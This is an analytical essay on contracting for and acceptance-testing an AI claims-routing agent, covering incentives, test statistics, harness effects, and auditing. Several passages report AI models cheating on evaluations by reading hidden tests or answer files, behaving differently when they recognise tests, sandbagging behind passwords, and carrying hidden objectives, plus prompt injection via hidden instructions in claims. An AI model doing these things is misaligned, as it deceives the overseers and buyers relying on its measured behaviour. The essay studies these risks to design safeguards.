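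A simplified version of their model shows how. The vendor puts effort *e*<sub>1</sub> into capability and *e*<sub>2</sub> into safety. It gains *b*<sub>1</sub> for each unit of capability effort, which is what the contract pays, and *b*<sub>2</sub> for each unit of safety effort, which is its own interest in safety, for example its reputation. Its profit is

*b*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> − ½(*e*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *e*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>) − *k e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>.

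The last term makes the two kinds of effort compete. When *k* is positive, each hour spent on capability makes the next hour of safety work more expensive, because both need the same engineers and computers. The vendor increases each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which gives *b*<sub>1</sub> = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *k e*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> = *e*<sub>2</sub> + *k e*<sub>1</sub>. Solving these two equations gives

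*e*<sub>1</sub> = (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *k b*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *k*<sup>2</sup>) and *e*<sub>2</sub> = (*b*<sub>2</sub> − *k b*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *k*<sup>2</sup>).

Let *b*<sub>2</sub> be 1 and *k* be 0.5. Suppose a unit of capability effort is worth 2 to the two sides together and a unit of safety effort is worth 3. The joint gain is the value of both efforts minus their cost to the vendor.

| Capability pay *b*<sub>1</sub> | Capability effort *e*<sub>1</sub> | Safety effort *e*<sub>2</sub> | Joint gain |
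|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the agency pays 2, the full value of capability, the vendor does no safety work, even though it cares about safety as much as before. The best rate here is 1, half the value of capability, and it would be lower if safety mattered more. Weak incentives on measured tasks keep people from neglecting unmeasured ones. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

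In the simplified version, the vendor does no capability work at a rate of 0.5. This is an exaggeration, because a real vendor on a flat fee still has to deliver a model that runs.

The argument depends on whether capability and safety compete. If *k* were 0, safety effort would stay at 1 whatever the agency paid for capability. If *k* were −0.5, so that work on one made the other easier, safety effort would rise from 1.67 to 2.67 as capability pay rose from 0.5 to 2. A negative *k* is possible for some work, since training a model to follow complicated instructions may also help it follow an instruction to stay in scope. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, which became better at finishing tasks while falling short on scope, suggests that the two can conflict in agents. But that is a single case, and it describes the resulting model rather than how the engineers divided their time.

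If routing and safety work do compete, the agency can lower *k* by having separate people do the safety work. Otherwise, a large routing bonus would give the vendor a reason to put its best engineers on routing and bill beginners' time to the $6 million safety line. The agency should either keep the bonus small or name the safety engineers in the contract and forbid the vendor to reassign them.

### Paying for engines by the hour

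Aircraft engines provide some of the best evidence that paying for outcomes can improve reliability. If an airline pays for repairs by time and materials, the repairer earns more when engines break more often. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays for working engines, for instance by the hour. In *Performance Contracting in After-Sales Service Supply Chains*, Kim, Cohen and Netessine (2007) report that private companies call this approach "power by the hour" and defence buyers call it "performance-based logistics". They also report that it was meant to replace fixed-price and cost-plus contracts.

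Such contracts could make engines more or less reliable. The manufacturer has a reason to prevent breakdowns, but an airline that no longer pays for each repair may treat its engines less carefully. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen, Kim and Netessine, 2012) tested this with data from a major engine manufacturer with customers on both kinds of contract.

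Comparing the two groups directly could mislead, because customers aren't assigned to contracts at random. If airlines with old engines prefer to pay by the hour, those contracts will look worse than they are. Guajardo and colleagues therefore used a two-stage statistical model that accounts for the choice of contract. They found that performance-based contracts had a positive and statistically significant effect on reliability. The data come from one manufacturer, and no statistical correction is as good as random assignment, but this is much stronger evidence than exists for any AI contract.

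The contracts probably worked because engine failures can be measured, traced and usually prevented. Engines need repairs often enough for a manufacturer with a large fleet to see whether better maintenance pays. A pilot will almost certainly notice when an engine stops, and engineers can take it apart to find out whether a worn part or a bird caused the failure. The manufacturer also knows how to prevent most failures, so a stronger incentive leads to better engines.

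The claims agency's model differs on all of these points. Its breaches are rare, easy to miss and hard to attribute to the vendor, which may not know how to prevent the next one. Dishonest claimants may also study the model's weaknesses before they file, whereas bird strikes on an engine are accidental.

Some failures of the AI system resemble engine failures. If the database crashes or the model takes ten minutes to open a claim, staff will notice at once, and the agency can reasonably pay by the hour of working service. The agency could also count the model's attempts to open records that the access controls block. There might be hundreds of these a month, all logged and harmless, so they would be better evidence of the vendor's care than the few breaches that succeed. But a vendor paid to reduce blocked attempts could train the model to avoid that one action without changing the rest of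 its behavior.

### Failures that nobody reports

Deductions give the vendor a reason to prevent breaches, but also to hide them. Suppose the vendor finds a breach in its own logs and thinks the agency has a 10% chance of discovering it independently. The vendor loses $50,000 if it reports the breach, but only $5,000 on average if it says nothing.

The agency could charge $10,000 for a breach that the vendor reports within a day, and $200,000 for one that the vendor knew about and concealed. Concealing a breach would then cost the vendor $20,000 on average, so reporting it would be cheaper. The vendor would also have a stronger reason to prevent breaches, because each one it found would cost it $10,000 instead of an average of $5,000. However, the agency would have to prove that the vendor knew, and the vendor could avoid knowing by searching its logs less often or keeping fewer of them.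 The agency should therefore specify the logging and searching in the contract and pay for that work whether or not it turns up breaches.

Each breach the agency proves saves it money, so its staff may start to count doubtful acts as breaches. The vendor's engineers will then be careful about what they say in front of agency staff, and the agency can lose the early warnings that its monthly meetings with the vendor are meant to produce. It may be wiser to make deductions small for honest mistakes and large for concealment.

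### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on an outcome that was very hard to define. If OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to July 2019, when OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

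That definition is difficult to apply. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters commentary from early 2026, asks whether anyone could measure systems against it before companies had put them to work, and notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to determine. It says Microsoft probably found the clause easy to concede in 2019. The question became more practical as models improved and more money depended on the answer.

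The two companies seem to have tried a financial measure next. In December 2024 The Information reported that their 2023 agreement recognised AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test about human work, not a replacement. An accountant can check profits more easily than a panel of economists can compare a model with the human workforce. But a company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that falls well short of AGI, or build an AGI and lose money because its rivals charge less. The parties could also still have argued over a forecast, because the reported wording covered profits the systems could generate. The measure suited Microsoft because OpenAI was far from meeting it, since OpenAI was losing money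 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). They also made less depend on that decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 with or without AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Reuters puts that share at about 20%, so for every $10 billion of OpenAI's yearly revenue, about $2 billion depended on the panel.

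OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it. A panel can deal with that conflict if both sides trust it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies had not published a clear definition, criteria or the names of the panel members. They may have agreed on these privately. If not, the panel could have ended a dispute, but neither company could have predicted its decision or planned for it. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

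Two months later the companies dropped the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would pay the revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026). The exclusivity was valuable, but nobody outside the companies can say how much the certainty was worth.

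No panel or court ever had to apply the clause. In its favour, it allowed a deal in 2019 that a demand for precision might have prevented, and the parties renegotiated before it did any harm. The renegotiation worked partly because each company had a great deal to offer the other. The claims agency would have much less to offer if it wanted to change an unworkable trigger after signing.

Reuters compares the clause with contracts that have better triggers. Catastrophe bonds pay out after disasters, and vague terms once led to long disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Many now depend on something concrete, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies often promise a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a certain date. A definite trigger can miss real losses, because a storm can flood a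 town without reaching the agreed wind speed. The claims agency could accept that kind of mismatch if it had a suitable measurement, but no instrument measures whether an agent has stayed in scope, and no regulator approves agents as the FDA approves drugs.

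## Acceptance tests

The claims agency can still set a limit on how often its model acts outside its scope, and test whether the model stays within it. Suppose the contract allows one unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, which comes to 200 a month at full use. Checking even this fairly generous limit takes thousands of test tasks, and the result depends on rules that the parties could easily leave vague.

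### What the parties have to agree on

The parties first need to define the behaviour. One workable rule is to count any attempt to open, change or disclose a record that isn't linked to the claim. This should include attempts that the access controls block, because they show what the model would do if a control failed. The simplest way to score a task is to count it as failed once, however many unauthorised actions the model takes in it. The agency can handle severity separately, for instance by rejecting any model that discloses a medical file during the test.

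The agency and the developer also have to agree on the tasks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another. The agency should therefore draw its tasks at random from last year's claims. It also needs a separate test for claims with hidden instructions, because a random sample will contain few of them. If 1% of claims include a hidden instruction, 3,000 tasks will include about 30, and a model that obeys one such instruction in 100 has a 74% chance of obeying none. If the model resists 299 hidden instructions in a row in the separate test, the agency can be 95% confident that it obeys fewer than 1% of instructions of that kind.

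*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of model clauses by Bridge, Costales and colleagues for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, advises buyers to specify where the test set comes from, how people label the answers, which metric applies and how often to repeat the test. It accepts that a vendor can make only statistical promises about accuracy. The clauses also limit refusals of properly formed requests for permitted tasks. The claims agency needs a similar limit alongside its scope test.

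The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits with which a tester runs the model. The agency should test the model in the harness it will use in daily work. It should also run the test itself or hire somebody to run it, because a vendor could run it five times and submit the best result. If only the vendor has the necessary equipment, the agency can send an observer. The UK government's *Model Agreement for Services Schedules*, for example, let the buyer appoint a "test witness".

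### How many tasks, and how many failures

If the model breaches scope in a fraction *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks without a breach is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The agency wants a model at the limit, with *p* = 0.001, to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. For a test that allows no failures, this gives

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 tasks.

This test protects the agency well, but it often rejects models that meet the contract's limit. A model that breaches scope at half the permitted rate would pass only about 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the vendor would need a model that breaches scope about once in 58,000 tasks, or 1/58 of the permitted rate. A vendor that understands this will raise its price or refuse the test.

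The agency can reduce the vendor's risk without increasing its own by testing the model on more tasks and allowing some failures. In each test in this table, a model at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The hours are calculated assuming that a reviewer needs three minutes to check each task.

| Failures allowed | Tasks | Chance that a model twice as good as required passes | Reviewer hours |
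|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 150 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 525 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | 850 |
| 22 | 31,400 | 95% | 1,570 |

The largest test keeps both error rates near 5%. At $60 an hour, its reviewers cost about $94,000, a small sum in a $40 million purchase. The vendor still needs a margin below the contract's breach limit, because a model with 0.9 breaches per 1,000 tasks complies with the contract but passes the test only about 14% of the time.

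A lawyer might write that "the measured rate shall not exceed 1 in 1,000". In a test of 3,000 tasks, this wording allows three failures. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass 65% of the time, and a model with twice that rate would pass 15% of the time. The parties should therefore write down the limit, the number of tasks and the number of failures allowed.

When failures are rare, marking mistakes can decide whether a model passes. If reviewers miss half the breaches in the largest test, a model whose breach rate is at the allowed limit appears to have half that rate, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 95%. If reviewers mark one harmless task in 1,000 as a breach, a model that never commits one has a 5% chance of passing. At least two people should check each suspected breach, and the agency should slip some known breaches into the test to see how many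 the reviewers catch.

Retesting also raises a model's chance of passing at least once. Under Ezel's *AI Model Development Agreement*, a template contract, the client tests the model and lists its deficiencies, the developer fixes them, and the client tests again. The parties fill in the number of failed attempts after which the client may terminate. A model that is still at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An agency that allows three attempts can keep that chance below 5% by requiring 4,093 clean tasks each time instead of 2,995.

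Each retest needs new tasks, since the vendor may have trained the model on the ones it failed. The count of tasks completed without failure also has to restart from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing it fail.

### Related tasks and determined attackers

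The calculation assumes that the results of different tasks are independent. Suppose the agency writes 100 template claims and makes 30 versions of each by changing the names and dates. If the model fails on every version of a template or on none, the agency has 100 independent tasks, not 3,000. A model that mishandles 1% of such templates breaches at ten times the permitted rate, but has a 37% chance of completing the test without a breach. Real claims can also be related, for example when one law firm files hundreds on the same form. The agency should take only a few claims from any one source, or count related claims as a single task.

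Difficult inputs cause a similar problem when a buyer adds a second model to check the first. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so multiplying the two models' failure rates can understate the risk. Suppose that in separate tests the claims model breaches scope once in 1,000 tasks and the checking model misses one breach in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected breach per 100,000 tasks. If all the breaches occur on unusual claims, and the checking model misses half the breaches on those claims, the actual rate is one per 2,000. The parties therefore have to test the two models together.

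The calculation also fails for attackers, because they don't choose their letters at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 reliably tricks the model. A test of 3,000 random wordings has about a 3% chance of including one that works, but an attacker can keep trying until one works, then post it online. The model may have passed the test fairly, but if 500 claimants copy that wording in a month, it commits 500 breaches, two and a half times the limit.

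A random sample can't measure how well a model will withstand people who learn from their failed attempts. To test that, the agency can give skilled testers a fixed time, say 300 hours, and let them change their methods as they go. The result shows how much effort it took to break the model, not how often it fails in normal use, so the contract should set a separate pass mark for this test, such as no disclosure of a medical file within the 300 hours.

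### Failures too rare to find by testing

A test needs more tasks as the permitted breach rate falls. If the limit were one breach in 100,000 tasks, a test with the same two 5% risks would need about 3.1 million tasks, or nearly 16 months of work at full use. The reviewers would cost about $9.4 million.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean test can establish on its own. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

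*t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore only 50%. Aviation authorities had set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems in civil aircraft. An observer would need to have watched the program run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 114,000 years, to have an even chance of another billion. In the claims example, 2,995 clean tasks give an even chance of another 2,995, or about 11 hours of full use. The chance of a month without a breach is about 1.5%.

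Finding and fixing faults takes longer as a program improves, because common faults appear early and rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, raising the estimated average time to the next failure from 289 to 1,054 units required almost twelve times as much total testing time. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

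An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can conclude more from a clean test, but a vendor's record provides only limited evidence. If the vendor's last five products all met their limits, and the buyer knows nothing else, the formula in the paper gives a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, that the next will too, assuming it is like the others. It is better to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. Under draft guidelines for the UK nuclear industry at the time, assessors were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate safety mechanisms.

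*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test task. A language model's answers vary, so a letter that fails to trick the model today might succeed once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate it for every query in a small test, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. They found that −ln *p*, where *p* is the highest value in a set, falls by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

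Suppose the worst of 100 hostile letters works once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. If *p* is the probability that the worst letter works, then −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the trend holds, two more tenfold increases in the number of letters bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 letters should work about 2% of the time. The agency could learn this even if none of the 1,000 letters had worked when each was tried once.

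Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests of worst-case misuse, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. These forecasts are too imprecise to set a pass mark, but the agency could treat a high forecast as a reason to order more testing. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, and assumed that the queries would come from the same source and that attackers would not adapt. The tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves with real tools.

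When one of these probabilities is as low as one in 10,000, a tester needs tens of thousands of runs to measure it, unless the vendor reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of runs by steering a model towards harmful answers and then correcting for the steering. The method estimates the risk for a particular query, so the tester doesn't need to predict which queries people will send.

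The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing the buyer can afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit. They added that cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, which made it more important to have a trustworthy test harness and rule for marking answers. Testers of frontier models had problems with both in 2026.

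### When the measuring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimates differed in how they treated attempts in which the model cheated, which it did often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the figure was 71 hours, and when it counted them as successes, it was more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the 95%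 range for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The same choice could decide whether the claims agency pays. The model must send 95% of claims to the right department. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 claims, it sends 900 correctly without cheating, gets 40 wrong, and gets 60 right by reading the answer file. It scores 90% if cheating counts as failure, 95.7% if the agency discards those 60 claims, and 96% if cheating counts as success. The contract should state that cheating counts as failure. Reading the answer file is also an unauthorised action, so the model would have 60 breaches of scope in 1,000 tasks.

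METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The claims agency should therefore set the wording in advance, and should not give sterner warnings in the test than it will give in daily use. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had a legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. The agency's contract should let testers report their conclusions to the agency without the vendor's approval, even if the vendor can keep technical secrets out of a public version.

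GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A buyer with a pass mark of 90% would have accepted the model only with the Provider Adapter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier OpenAI complaint about the official harness, reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two features turned on.

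Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The two are easy to confuse. Astra's score of 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison.

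The claims agency could use a common harness to compare bids and its own working harness for acceptance. It should attach a fixed version of the software and the settings to the contract. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so a vendor could pass at a setting the agency doesn't plan to pay for every day. The scope test also has to use the working harness, because a harness that makes a model better at finishing tasks may also give it more ways to leave its scope, and a weak one could make the model look safer than it is.

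The tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each marked automatically by hidden tests. Expert engineers had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. In one problem, a solution had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name the model had no reason to choose. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

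The audited problems were among the hardest for models, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 84%. A buyer who demanded 90% would in effect be asking for a model that had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory, and that models did better on problems they had seen.

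OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). This time, some faults raised models' scores, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The earlier audit was less likely to find such faults because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

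The claims agency and its vendor should therefore check the test together before they sign, using a small sample of tasks that they then discard. The other tasks should stay secret until the test. Afterwards, either side should be able to challenge the marking of a task, and a named expert should decide. The vendor will challenge the failures, so the agency needs to check a random sample of the passes.

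### Accepting the model in stages

Suppose the model commits 26 breaches in the 31,400-task test, four more than the contract allows. Its measured rate is 0.83 per 1,000, below the limit, but a model exactly at the limit would commit 26 or fewer about 19% of the time. The agency could reject the model and lose months, or waive the result and weaken its contract. Conditional acceptance is often a better choice: the agency accepts the model for a restricted use, lists the remaining defects, and sets a date for fixing each one.

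The template schedules for UK public contracts that allow a test witness also provide for a conditional certificate when a vendor reaches a milestone. The UK government's *Schedule 8 (Implementation Plan and Testing)* (2025) defines a "material" test issue as one at either of the two most severe levels. The claims agency could use the same distinction, accepting the model conditionally if it sometimes opens the wrong form but not if it discloses medical files.

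A certificate should not end the vendor's responsibility. Under the UK government schedules, issuing one does not transfer the risk that the work falls short of the buyer's requirements. According to Ezel, acceptance "establishes contractual conformance only" and does not establish safety outside the agreed test conditions. Under an optional clause in its template, the client accepts the model by staying silent for a set number of days, but only for the listed tests. The claims agency should still be careful with such a clause. Ten reviewers working 35 hours a week would take about 31 days to check 31,400 tasks, so a 30-day limit would expire before they finished.

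During supervised trial use, the model handles real claims, but staff must approve each action before it takes effect. If the agency starts with a tenth of its claims, or 20,000 tasks a month, it will reach 31,400 tasks in about seven weeks. It can count the unauthorised actions that the model proposes, apply the same pass mark of 22, and give the model more work if it passes. Using real claims avoids the problem of unrealistic test tasks, and a proposed breach does no harm if staff stop it.

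But people who approve thousands of correct actions tend to stop looking closely. To measure how many breaches its staff miss, the agency could insert 100 fake ones into the queue without telling them. If they catch 80 of the fakes and record 20 real breaches, the agency should assume there were about 25 real ones. The trial also provides little evidence about attacks, because dishonest claimants have had only a few weeks to study the model, so the agency still needs the separate attack test. The model might also act differently once nobody is approving its actions.

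Retained payment gives the vendor a reason to finish the work, and keeping money is much easier than suing to get it back. Under the UK government's *Call Off Schedule 13 Mobilisation Plan and Testing*, a milestone payment follows the issue of a "satisfaction certificate". The claims agency could hold back $4 million of its $28 million build price, then release $1 million after the acceptance test, $1 million after the supervised trial and $2 million after a year of full use within the limit. The last sum, like any milestone payment, should exceed the likely cost of earning it, which here is the cost of a repair.

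The vendor will probably raise its price to cover the delay. If its capital costs 10% a year, waiting a year for $2 million costs it $0.2 million. It will also worry that the agency might find excuses not to pay. The contract should therefore specify what breach count releases each sum, give the agency a deadline for producing the count, and let the named expert settle any dispute.

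## Opaque methods and the buyer's right to look inside

In an acceptance test, the claims agency gives the model tasks and scores its outputs without learning how the vendor produced the result. This is good enough for routing claims but less convincing for the scope clause, because a model can pass for reasons that won't hold in use.

### Secrets and gaps in knowledge

The agency may not know what data the vendor trained on or which base model the vendor started from. It probably can't see the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every task), how the vendor scored the model's behaviour during training, or which examples taught the model to stay in scope. Subcontractors may have labelled the data or may run the servers. After acceptance, the agency can't easily tell whether the model handling its claims is still the one that passed.

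Much of this opacity is commercial secrecy. The vendor knows what is in its system prompt and whom it paid to label data, but it keeps this private because a rival could copy the work or an attacker could study it. A contract can require the vendor to disclose such facts, though the buyer will have to pay for the disclosure.

In other cases the vendor doesn't know the answer either. It can list every document in a training set without knowing what the model learned from them. It knows its own reward formula, but not whether the model learned to stay in scope or only to appear to. A firm that builds on another developer's model may not even have the list of documents. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public buyers, include an article on training data. A drafting note warns that this article assumes the supplier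 or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets.

A vendor that must answer every question will be tempted to guess. The agency should therefore accept "we don't know" as an answer and pay for an investigation where the missing answer matters.

### How an unsafe model can pass

The vendor may have trained the model on the test, which can happen by accident. The agency plans to draw its test tasks from last year's claims and may also give the vendor claims from that year to train on, so it has to set the test claims aside before it hands over the rest. A vendor that knows what the tests contain can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw.

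The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Research up to 2025 found that frontier models can notice an evaluation and behave differently in it, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the same warning about its simulations with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Suppose the claims model breaches scope in 10 of every 1,000 tasks it believes are real, and in none it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of the test tasks, its measured rate is 0.5 per 1,000, and it passes the agency's largest test 95% of the time. In use it would commit 2,000 breaches a month, ten times the limit. Running the test on live claims helps, because the model then has fewer clues that it is being tested.

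A third possibility is that training has given the model a hidden objective that its ordinary answers don't reveal. Researchers have planted such objectives to test whether auditors can find them.

### What auditors find with more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, methods and the developer's own test results.

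They argue against relying on black-box audits because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, and no finite set of queries can guarantee anything about the rest without further assumptions. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer. The model's internal activity can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if no classifier can tell from this activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, the model is unlikely to be flattering users according to their politics. The claims agency's testers could similarly check whether the internal activity differs between test claims and real ones.

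Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams provide only weak evidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data.

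The auditors did much worse in a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and internal probes, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one that was hiding its ability and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which was still worse than guessing.

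Training on a single correct worked example, however, restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding it. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove concealment. The right to train a copy is still worth having for a buyer that cares more about what a model can do than why it underperformed. The game involved only a few models, built by people trying to deceive, so it can't provide a general detection rate.

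Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, each in two ways, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box method in which a second model wrote many passages for the target to continue. The tools that read or altered internal activity did worse than the black-box tool, and one of them did worse than ordinary chat.

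These results weaken the case for white-box access but don't overturn it. The investigator was a fairly small model on a limited budget, and its white-box tools did not include training the target or reading its training records. "Black-box" also covers more than most customers get. The best tool bypasses the chat format, and a related one forces the model to begin its answer with words the auditor chooses. A vendor's normal interface may allow neither. A contract that grants "black-box access" should therefore list the permitted operations.

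Suppose the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to 6.7% if the audit finds 35.5% of faults, and to 4.5% if it finds 58%. The detection rate also depends on how the fault arose. The best tool found over 80% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but gave little advantage on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing. An agency that knows nothing about how its model was trained can't tell which rate applies.

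*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since queries show how the actual system behaves, and notes that this access carries less risk than deeper access. An auditor who reads every training record but never runs the model could miss a fault that a claimant would quickly find by querying it.

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

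After acceptance, a vendor can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a customer could notice. Earlier classifiers could identify which of several different models wrote a text with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish a model from its quantised copy, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Asking the model its name didn't help either, because it usually gave only the name of its model family, and a system prompt could make it claim to be a different model.

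A statistical comparison of outputs detected substitution for some larger models when the provider replaced every answer with one from a substitute model. When only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the test detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

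A partial swap could matter a lot to the agency. Suppose the accepted model breaches scope in 0.5 of every 1,000 tasks and a cheaper copy does so in 5. If the vendor sends 20% of the tasks to the copy, monthly breaches rise from 100 to 280, which is over the limit of 200.

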